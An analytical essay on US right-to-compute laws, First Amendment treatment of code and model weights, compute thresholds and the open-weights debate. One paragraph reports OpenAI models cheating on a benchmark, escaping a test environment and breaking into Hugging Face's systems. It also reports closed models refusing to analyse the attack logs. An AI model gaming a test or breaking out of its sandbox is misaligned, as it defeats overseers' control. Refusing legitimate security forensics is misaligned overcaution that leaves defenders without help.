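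Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, raises an idea that goes further than access. Byrne, a lawyer who defends American companies against foreign internet regulators, remarks that one could just as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to release its weights, giving everyone a "personal defense AI" under a "Second Amendment for AI". He offers this to show how little evidence supports any drastic policy. If adopted, the proposal would entitle everyone to weights that belong to Anthropic, which is odd for a right that is based on property.

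### Individuals, companies and scale

Supporters of a right to compute often write about families, students and small businesses, but Barkley and Chinault would extend it to "people and organizations". *Citizens United* (2010) gives them some support, because the US Supreme Court treated corporations as associations of citizens who keep their speech rights when they act together.

A company has no cognition for a computer to amplify, though, so the argument from thought applies to it only through its owners, staff and customers. Customers have a real interest, since silencing an AI company also deprives them of its model's answers. But that interest hardly extends to every decision the company makes about training, and many customers would probably want someone to test the model before they use it.

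Owning a tool also differs from using it at any scale. A person can cook dinner without a permit but needs one to open a restaurant, even if the stove is the same. With AI the difference in scale is far larger. One processor that performs 10^14 operations a second, roughly the speed of a good graphics card in a home computer, would reach the usual compute threshold after

10^26 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^12 seconds ≈ 32,000 years

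A developer would need about 116,000 such processors running continuously to finish in 100 days. Data-centre chips are faster, so about 29,000 would be enough if each could perform 10^15 operations a second and used 40% of that capacity for useful work.

Nobody will cross this threshold by accident at home. That alone doesn't justify it, because people keep a right even when most of them can't afford to exercise it, as with owning a newspaper. But a project with tens of thousands of processors is an industrial activity, and governments often require permits for industrial activities that could harm other people.

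### What the "code is speech" cases decided

The programmers' slogan "code is speech" would give computing much stronger protection. It comes from *Bernstein v. United States*, a dispute over 1990s encryption export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, along with a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both.

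Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote that the export rules were a prior restraint, a limit on speech before publication, because they required a licence to publish scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

The decision was narrower than the slogan because it concerned source code, which programmers read and use to exchange ideas (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The court declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) overstates the decision when it says the court denied protection to object code. The ruling also isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew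 it to rehear the case before more judges. The government settled with Bernstein before they could decide.

Other courts still followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, objected that anything can express information about itself. Handing someone a padlock can explain well how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

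In February 2026 the Third Circuit read the First Amendment more narrowly in a dispute over files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who lacked a manufacturer's licence. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment covers some code but not purely functional code with "no actual or intended expressive use". The publisher, Defense Distributed, had not given the court enough facts to tell which kind its files were.

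Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August, asks the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict between *Junger* and the Third Circuit's rule. Under *Junger*, a court accepts that code is speech, then considers its function when deciding how much regulation to allow. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the publisher must first show that the code expresses something. A developer who published model weights would find it much harder to have them protected as speech in the Third Circuit.

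None of these courts ruled on model weights. Rozenshtein thinks weights fall outside the First Amendment because they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read and that people use to operate a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing them as conduct. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. He argues that a language model's weights are encoded speech and reflect the judgment of the people who chose the training text. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

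Paradis has a good answer to the point about readability, but his conclusion goes too far. He argues that laws about the size of language models need strict scrutiny, as would a law about the resolution of images. But *Ward* suggests that a rule that ignores the content of weights could face only intermediate scrutiny, even if weights are speech. Paradis's argument also leaves out models of proteins or board games, which he would treat like other scientific data. So it could give less protection to a biological model than to a chatbot, and the biological model may be more dangerous.

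The cases are even less relevant to training. Bernstein wanted to publish a program, not to run it on thousands of processors. A reader commenting on *LLMs and SCOTUS*, an essay claiming that free-speech law rules out almost all AI regulation, makes the natural objection that safety testing and the handling of training data are conduct rather than speech, even when the product generates language.

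*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) offers the best reason to treat some training as expression. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply models that would assist with mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, provided these were legal. Özden argues that Anthropic would have had to train new models with values it rejects, and that *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) protects it from such an order. In that case, the Supreme Court sided with a website designer who didn't want to create sites for same-sex weddings. If Özden is right, the First Amendment protects cautious developers as well as fast ones. But limiting the size of a training run, or requiring developers to report it, does not dictate a model's values.

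Some supporters of a right to compute recognise that the old cases settle little. According to TheZvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, wrote in mid-2026 that they needed to move beyond "code is speech" and find good test cases on creating and using frontier AI.

A licensing requirement could survive even if the courts treated AI models as speech. Mark and Scher, who favour controls on dangerous AI, say it would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. The licensing scheme in *Bernstein* failed largely because it lacked such safeguards.

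### Four hard examples

Barkley and Chinault imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. The argument for a right to compute is most convincing in this case, because the family owns the machine, uses it to read and write, and bothers nobody. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state has no business telling a man alone in his house what to read, although Barthold concedes that the decision rested partly on privacy in the home.

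The threshold of 10^26 operations would not affect this family. Four graphics cards running for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or one eight-thousandth of the threshold. Limits on publishing weights matter more, since a home machine can run a model that only a data centre could train. Rozenshtein accepts that such limits may sometimes violate users' rights, but notes that most people use AI through the cloud and never need the weights.

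If a court applied strict scrutiny to a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations, the ban would probably fail. Preventing an attack that could kill thousands of people is surely a compelling interest, but the ban would not be narrowly tailored, because the threshold covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones.

A duty to test is easier to defend, because the test separates harmless models from dangerous ones and lets the harmless ones proceed. The Supreme Court has also said that narrow tailoring need not be perfect, as Mark and Scher point out. The claim that compute thresholds fail strict scrutiny is therefore too general, because a threshold only determines which developers have a duty, and the burden depends on what that duty is.

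When a data centre is built beside a town, the owner's property rights can conflict with those of the neighbours, who may have to live with fan noise and higher electricity bills. A newspaper's printing plant obeys zoning and noise rules, and it would be strange to give a data centre more freedom. ALEC evidently agrees, since its model bill counts preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest. But if the council allowed data centres for banking and refused them for chatbots because it disliked what chatbots say, the refusal would be more like Minnesota's tax on ink than a noise rule.

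Right-to-compute laws protect only lawful purposes, so they would not protect someone who used a model to make a biological weapon. The developer who trained or released the model is a harder case, and may have broken no law. Mark and Scher think that instructions for a bioweapon would still count as speech, so a rule requiring developers to block them would face strict scrutiny, though they expect it could pass. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

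Paradis also sees legal support for stopping AI systems from explaining, for example, how to make illegal drugs. The harder disagreement is about releasing weights, because users can remove a filter from a model they have downloaded.

In 1979 a federal judge, fearing a comparable catastrophe, stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge acted before any harm occurred, but the order became useless once a newspaper published similar material, and the government dropped the case.

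The principle that law should punish harmful conduct, not restrict capability, is least convincing for pathogens. Barkley and Chinault would allow precautions for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, because of the harm an accident could cause. It is hard to see why a model that could help start an epidemic should be treated more leniently.

### Could a high threshold lead to permits for everyone?

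Accelerationists have a serious reply to the point that 10^26 operations are far more than any household could run. Barkley and Chinault concede that the thresholds in SB 1047, the Californian safety bill vetoed in 2024, targeted only the largest developers. They object that the bill would have set a "permission slip precedent", making it easier to regulate at any threshold later. Once an agency has staff and application forms, it may only need to lower the threshold to extend its reach.

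Thresholds already differ widely. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models at 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, required reports at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A single graphics card would need about 32 years to reach 10^23, but 116 cards, a number within reach of a university, could do it in 100 days.

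There are also good reasons to change the threshold. LawAI, which supports thresholds, expects them to need updating as algorithms improve. A government that wanted to keep covering models with the same abilities would have to lower them. Even a fixed threshold applies to more people as chips get cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run at the threshold would cost about 3% of today's price after ten years.

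So the fear is reasonable, but it is a better objection to licences than to thresholds in general, because a duty to publish test results doesn't require developers to get permission, however many of them it covers. Legislators can also require a new vote before anyone lowers the threshold, or exempt training runs below a certain cost.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees. The order did not depend on a compute threshold. By the end of the month the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the department's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. An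 unexplained order to a single company is closer to the unchecked discretion in Bernstein's case than a published threshold would be.

The episode supports the accelerationists' warning that governments will demand permits for AI. But it weakens their argument that the way to prevent this is to fight compute thresholds, because an administration hostile to safety legislation imposed the permit requirement under existing export law. A state right-to-compute law could not have helped Anthropic, since states cannot override federal export controls.

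## Right-to-compute laws

Montana enacted a right to compute on April 16, 2025, when Governor Greg Gianforte signed Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act. No other state appears to have enacted such a general right since then. No court appears to have applied Montana's act, so its effect can still only be judged from its wording.

The sponsor of SB 212, the Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, came to the subject through cryptocurrency. In 2023 he secured the country's first law protecting Bitcoin mining, in which people run computers to earn new coins, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Barkley and Chinault credit the Frontier Institute, a Montana policy group, with getting SB 212 enacted, and write of "broad bipartisan support". That description fits the Senate, which passed the bill 50–0, better than the House, which passed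 it 61–38, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025).

### The text of Montana's act

The act's central sentence requires government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is strict scrutiny, which puts the burden of proof on the government. The sentence also contains the clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", which can be read in two ways. It could mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, or that only restrictions that infringe them have to pass the test. On the second reading, a company would first have to prove a violation of its constitutional rights, so the act would add very little to the constitution. The findings in the enrolled act favour the first reading,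 because they apply the test to "any restrictions".

Computational resources are "any tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure", digital or analog, that help people to compute, store, send or use information. The examples include hardware, software, sensors, networks and cryptography. Read literally, the definition also covers telephones and filing cabinets, and a school district that banned phones in class would have to show a compelling interest. A judge would probably try to avoid that result, but the only obvious ways are to read the definition narrowly or to apply the compelling-interest test leniently. Either would weaken the right in the cases its supporters care about.

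Under the act, a "government action" can be a law, ordinance, rule, condition, test or permit that restricts the "common or intended use" of a computing tool. Because the definition includes tests, a requirement to evaluate an AI model before release could face the same scrutiny as a licence. The act covers the state, counties, cities and towns, and "any branch" of state or local government.

A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act gives four examples:

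- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy;
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content with actual knowledge of what it is;
- preventing or abating common-law nuisances that data centres create.

The list of interests is not exhaustive, so a court could add others, such as preventing an epidemic. The original bill accepted only interests "in public health or safety", and it also applied the test to government fees. The second version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) still contained both provisions, so legislators must have removed them after the committee stage. Both changes favour governments, although a county that sets a fee by ordinance may still have to defend the ordinance.

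Another section provides that nothing in the act preempts federal law, which no state statute could do. The act has no section on remedies, gives nobody an express right to sue, and puts no agency in charge, so a company would have to rely on the ordinary procedures for challenging a government decision.

### How a shutdown duty became a risk policy

The act puts one duty on private companies, which was much stronger in Zolnikov's original bill. The version the Montana Legislature first printed in January 2025 would have required anyone who used AI to control a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The operator would also have had to keep a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to review and test it every year.

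Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that removed all of this, according to the Montana Legislature's copy. The amended bill instead requires the operator to develop a risk management policy "after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take into account recognised guidance, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The Senate's energy and technology committee approved the amended bill 13–0 on February 25.

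An operator can consider guidance and then depart from it. The act sets no deadline for the policy, requires no testing or review, and doesn't make the operator show the policy to anyone.

The amendment also limited the duty to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". MultiState points out that the act doesn't define the phrase. Colorado's 2024 AI law used it for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the duty might not cover an AI that runs a power station's turbines. Another exemption covers systems that communicate in natural language to answer questions or generate content, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. The operator of a water plant could argue that this exempts an agent built on a language model, even if the agent adjusts the pumps.

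Several supporters still praise the version of Montana's law that Zolnikov abandoned. Lee and Castro, in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, write that the law requires operators to maintain mechanisms for people to take control in an emergency. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market institute in Michigan, lists a shutdown mechanism and an annual review as the law's two important requirements for companies. These mistakes matter because the same writers recommend the law to other states as a balance between freedom and safety, although most of its safety requirements are gone.

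### Three measures under the act

A court applying the act would have to ask five questions in roughly this order:

1. Did a state or local body act?
2. Does the measure restrict the private ownership or use of a computing tool?
3. Is the purpose of that use lawful?
4. Does the measure serve a compelling interest?
5. Could a less restrictive measure serve it as well?

Suppose a Montana agency requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations. The agency is part of the state, a licence is a permit, and training a model to translate documents is a lawful purpose. The agency could defend the licence as a way to prevent attacks that might kill thousands of people. That interest isn't among the four examples, but it plainly concerns protecting the public. The last question would be harder for the agency, because the developer would suggest a duty to report the run or test the finished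 model, and the agency would have to explain why neither was enough. It might succeed if it had evidence that the danger arises during training, for instance because spies could steal the weights before anyone tested them, but it would probably lose without such evidence.

Suppose a county bans data centres. It might argue that it is only regulating land, since the company can still own its servers and run them elsewhere. A court might accept this for a zoning rule that keeps all industry out of a residential district, but would be unlikely to accept it for a ban that names data centres. The act does recognise the prevention of common-law nuisances, meaning unreasonable interference with the neighbours' use of their own land. Constant fan noise could qualify. Higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland are harder to class as nuisances, and the county would have to persuade a judge that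 they involve an interest of the highest order. Even for noise, a decibel limit or a minimum distance from houses would be less restrictive, so a court would probably strike down the ban but uphold a decibel limit.

A carefully drafted law against deepfakes is the easiest to defend. Suppose it punishes anyone who knowingly posts a fabricated sexual image of a real person without consent. This matches the third example almost word for word, and no milder measure would obviously protect the victim. The result is less certain if the state fines the company whose image generator the offender used. The company did not distribute the image, let alone knowingly, and it would argue that punishing the offender is less restrictive.

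### The circle in "lawful purposes"

The answer to the third question can make the other four irrelevant. The act protects computing only for lawful purposes, and legislatures decide what is lawful. If the state forbids unlicensed training, its lawyers can argue that such training is now unlawful and that the act therefore doesn't protect it. On that reading, the right would cover only what the government had not yet restricted.

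A court can avoid this circularity by asking whether the purpose is lawful apart from the restriction under challenge. Translating documents is a lawful purpose whether or not the developer has a licence. Defrauding pensioners is not, because fraud was already a crime before computers were used to commit it. Barkley and Chinault appear to have this distinction in mind when they write that a thief who works through online platforms would still face charges. The act supports their reading by listing deepfakes as a compelling interest. The legislature would have had no reason to list them if every new prohibition took the prohibited use outside the act by making it unlawful.

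This reading preserves the right but leaves a problem with new kinds of harm. Someone may use AI to do something that no law yet forbids, as happened with sexual deepfakes in many states. That use is then lawful by default, and the first law against it has to pass strict scrutiny. Supporters of permissionless innovation might welcome that, since they want proof of harm before regulation. But to prevent a harm that could be very large the first time it happened, the government would have to justify its rule with forecasts alone.

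### From Montana to other states

The wording of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) model bill indicates that ALEC copied it from Montana's act, although some accounts have treated the model as the source. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes only that the two are nearly identical. ALEC's list of compelling interests includes the risk management policy, which Zolnikov's amendment added to Montana's list in place of the ability to shut the AI down. The model also lacks the wording on public health or safety that Montana's legislators later cut. Some of its clauses refer to "sections 1 through 7", which is Montana's numbering, although the model has nine sections. ALEC left out the section that requires the risk policy, so a state that adopted the model unchanged would list the policy as a compelling interest without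 requiring anyone to write one.

Bills in South Carolina and Ohio seem to be based on Montana's text rather than on the model. Both contain the risk policy duty and repeat Montana's reference to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

| State | Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | Law since April 2025 |
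| Arizona | HB 2342, on computing at home | Law since April 2025 |
| Idaho | SB 1067, against state and local limits on AI | Stalled in committee in 2025 |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | House rejected it in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | House passed it in March 2026; Senate sent it to interim study in May |
| South Carolina | H. 4657 | In a House committee since January 2026 |
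| Ohio | HB 392 | House committee approved it in June 2026; no floor vote by November |

New Hampshire legislators considered creating the right by constitutional amendment and by statute. The proposed amendment, CACR 6, said that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", with no exceptions, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026). Voters would have decided on it in November 2026, but the House rejected it by voice vote. Its sponsor, Keith Ammon, also introduced HB 1124, a bill modeled on Montana's, and had an AI tool deliver spoken testimony for it. A House committee advanced the bill 15–0. New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) records that a Senate committee then voted 5–0 for interim study, and the full Senate agreed on May 14. Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026) lists the bill as not having become law.

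South Carolina's H. 4657 was still in committee in March 2026, and bills there lapse when the two-year session ends, as it did this year. Ohio's HB 392 has advanced furthest of the bills still pending, with five committee hearings listed on the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page. The Abundance Institute, the Buckeye Institute, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute all testified in favour. The only opposing witness was from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group. According to the Mackinac Center, the opposing testimony concerned data centres' water use rather than the right itself. HB 392 will also lapse unless both chambers pass it before the end of December.

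### Whom do the laws protect?

A legislature can't bind its successors with an ordinary statute. If Montana's legislature passed a licensing law for AI models in 2027, a court that found it in conflict with the Right to Compute Act would normally follow the later and more specific statute. The legislature could also declare in the new law that the licence was narrowly tailored, or repeal the Act. SB 212 covers any "law" and any "branch" of government, so its drafters evidently hoped to restrain the legislature too, but only a constitutional amendment could do that. The bill's findings connect computing with the property and expression clauses of Montana's constitution, but courts aren't bound by the legislature's reading of those clauses.

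Unlike the legislature, state agencies and local governments cannot repeal a state statute, so the act mainly shifts power from them to the legislature. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) shows that the act is codified in a chapter called "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property".

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392) restricts political subdivisions and state agencies, but since its first draft it has explicitly excluded the General Assembly from the definition of "state agency". Ohio's cities may be able to challenge such a law in a way that Montana's counties cannot, because the Ohio constitution gives cities powers of their own. In *Canton v. State* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a state law does not override those powers if it only limits what cities may regulate. HB 392 nearly fits that description, although its requirement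 to write risk policies might help the state defend it.

Supporters such as Barkley and Chinault reply that an explicit right gives "courts, agencies, and future lawmakers a clear baseline" and prevents regulation from gradually expanding. Future lawmakers can ignore the baseline, but only by a public vote, which is politically harder than letting an agency write a rule. In its testimony *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, goes further and claims that the right requires a state legislature to weigh the burdens of its proposals and gives innovators redress. The claim about the legislature is wrong, because the bill exempts it. Any redress would depend on the courts, since the bill creates no right to sue.

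These supporters could make a better reply by citing the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, but they don't. It is also an ordinary statute that imposes strict scrutiny, on federal restrictions of religious practice, and Congress can exempt any later law from it. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court relied on it to excuse some family-owned companies from covering certain contraceptives in their staff's health insurance. So a statutory right can have considerable force as long as the legislature doesn't repeal it or make exceptions to it. But the 1993 act has two provisions that SB 212 lacks. It expressly allows people to raise it in court as a claim or a defence, and it applies to later federal laws unless they explicitly exclude it.

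The right could still help an individual against a town council. Arizona's HB 2342, for example, stops local governments from restricting a person's use of computing power at home. Montana's act would protect that person too, but it protects the owner of a 500-acre data centre in the same terms. Gizmodo reports that critics fear large corporations will benefit most. Nothing in the Montana act favours large owners, but councils rarely try to stop people from using laptops, while many are trying to stop data centres.

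Some supporters want the laws to help with that. The Reason Foundation argued that the country needs more data centres, and it objected to the public nuisance exception in Ohio's bill because "hostile localities" might use it to extract money from them after construction. In the bill as first printed, the exception covered "preventing and remediating" nuisances. The committee's version covers only remediating them, so a town might have to wait for the noise to begin before it could act. Ohio's list of interests also lacks Montana's statement that other interests may qualify. The Mackinac Center, by contrast, says that states can deal with data-centre zoning separately from the right to compute. That would require the laws to exempt zoning, which neither Montana's act nor Ohio's bill does.

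### The backlash against data centres

While supporters were promoting these bills around the country, state legislators were turning against the data centres that house most computing. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, examined about 473 bills on data centres from 2026 legislative sessions, some of which began as early as the start of 2025. About 11% would create or increase incentives for developers, compared with 32% of some 300 bills in his earlier survey. Almost 90% addressed problems that data centres cause or proposed to investigate them. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice network, so his sympathies are clear, but the enacted laws show the same change. By the end of July, legislatures had passed 47 measures, including 16 that imposed new regulations and nine that cut existing incentives. Only two increased incentives, and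 both passed in April 2025.

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven laws on the environmental and consumer effects of data centres (Ortiz, 2026, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*). Opponents have often done better locally. In June, Collins (2026, *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*) found that state bills to restrict data centres were struggling while towns and councils were "winning".

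Ohio's legislature has advanced HB 392 while also considering new regulations for data centres. In March the House voted unanimously for a commission to study data centres. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio House Passes Bill Establishing the Ohio Data Center Study Commission* (2026) lists farmland, noise, water and energy demand among the reasons. On June 2 Governor Mike DeWine paused the tax exemptions for data centres. By June 10, when the House committee reported HB 392, the Senate had expanded the study bill into a broad set of regulations. These included a separate class of electricity rates meant to make data centres pay for the power they use, according to WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill* (2026). The Senate kept the bill on its calendar for a later vote. Downs's *Agreement on Data Centers Falters as Ohio Lawmakers Go on Recess* (2026) reports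 that lawmakers then left for the summer without agreeing on data centres.

A right-to-compute law would leave much of this activity alone, because ending a tax exemption or commissioning a study doesn't restrict anyone's use of a computer. As explained above, it also wouldn't block regulations that a legislature enacts itself. It would most threaten local bans and moratoria, which are also where opponents of data centres have had the most success. The Local Solutions Support Center, which monitors state limits on local power, counted 12 bills in nine states that would promote AI or stop local governments from restricting it (*State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*, 2026). Only two were advancing in late April, and the Senate shelved one of them, New Hampshire's HB 1124, three weeks later. Meanwhile, Bernard found other legislators giving local governments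 more zoning power over data centres, or requiring them to use it.

Most of the people behind the local bans are not the opponents that the right-to-compute movement had in mind. Barkley and Chinault warn about compute thresholds and licences for advanced models, which AI safety advocates have proposed. Some local activists do object to AI itself, but Bernard found almost no sign of that objection in state bills on data centres, which concern power, water and land. If a court applies Montana's act, the first case may well be about a county's objection to fan noise, and the judge's reading of "narrowly tailored" would then guide any later case about a dangerous model.

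## The claim that model weights must circulate freely

A right to own a computer is worth less to someone who cannot get a capable model to run on it. Many accelerationists therefore defend open-weight models as well, alongside programmers and academics who share little else with them. They argue roughly as follows:

1. The greatest danger from AI is that a few companies, or one government, will control it.
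2. Published weights disperse that control. They also let outsiders examine a model, and let small companies build on it without a large company's permission.
3. Limits on publishing weights remove these protections.
4. Such limits are therefore illegitimate.

The first three steps don't fully support the fourth. Even if concentrated control is the greatest danger, other dangers could be serious enough to justify a limit, and some limits leave most of the protections in place.

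### Open weights, open source and kinds of restriction

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reserves "fully open-source" for models whose developers release the code and training data along with the weights. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but not the full training code or data.

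Open weights allow outsiders more scrutiny than a closed model does, but much less than the comparison with open-source software suggests. Programmers can read source code and find out why a program misbehaves. Researchers with a model's weights can test it on as many questions as they like, record what happens inside it and retrain it, and no company can stop them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But researchers can't see what the developer trained the model on, and nobody can yet interpret the weights well enough to rule out bad behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

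A ban on release would stop developers from publishing weights at all, while a condition on release, such as passing a test, would stop only the models that don't meet it. Much of what American officials have discussed instead concerns who may use Chinese models that are already online.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Developers subject to the law | Prevents it |
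| Mandatory test before release | Developers subject to the law | Prevents it if the model fails |
| Ban on use by American companies | American users | None |
| Ban on use in federal contracts | Government contractors | None |
| Export controls on chips | Sellers of chips | Indirect, since foreign developers can train less capable models |

### Who can switch a model off

The fear of concentrated control gained a concrete example in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls. Both were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The Next Web reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, a day after Fable went offline and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have kept running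 it regardless of what the American or Chinese government ordered.

Large American companies already have this kind of independence. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one. Smaller companies may depend on open models even more. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents Silicon Valley start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He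 speaks for companies that want cheap models, but the figures from Airbnb and DoorDash suggest the demand is real.

However, publishing weights disperses control only over existing models. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and any of them can stop publishing. According to a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Chinese developers have begun to require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Most people also lack the hardware to run the largest models and would have to rent it, so some of the power that open weights take from AI laboratories passes to cloud companies and chipmakers.

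### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that a developer can't recall them or stop users from retraining the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The House committee estimates that removing safeguards from a very capable Zhipu model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. CyberScoop reports that security experts expect the main beneficiaries to include low-level criminals, who until now lacked the skill for serious attacks.

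The danger has grown with the models' abilities. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also rated the model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. A few weeks later, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committee cites. The attack is evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed without the model.

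That gap is the basis of the main reply to the objection. Defenders of open weights say that the right measure is the added risk:

added risk = risk if the developer releases the weights − risk if it does not

The second term includes everything criminals can already do with search engines, closed models and older open models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, makes this argument when it says that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems", as quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

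An incident in July 2026 supports Nvidia's point. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face's staff turned to open models they could run themselves. One of these, GLM-5.2, reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web. Keeping weights private had not prevented the attack, and open weights helped Hugging Face investigate it. But criminals could use the same open models to examine attack code.

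Added risk is a sensible measure, but it depends heavily on what was already available. If an equally capable Chinese model is already online, an American laboratory can fairly say that withholding its own weights protects almost nobody. Most of the added risk comes from the first model to reach a new level of ability. Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth of its previous level, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but together the releases would multiply the chance by 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

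A developer can lower the risk before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Removing cyberattack material reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the increase. Hacking probably draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had every reason to keep. Still, restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal, because the user has to find the material and train the model on it. The removal also doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general ability much. By early December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index of ability run by the independent tester Artificial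 Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

### The dispute of July 2026

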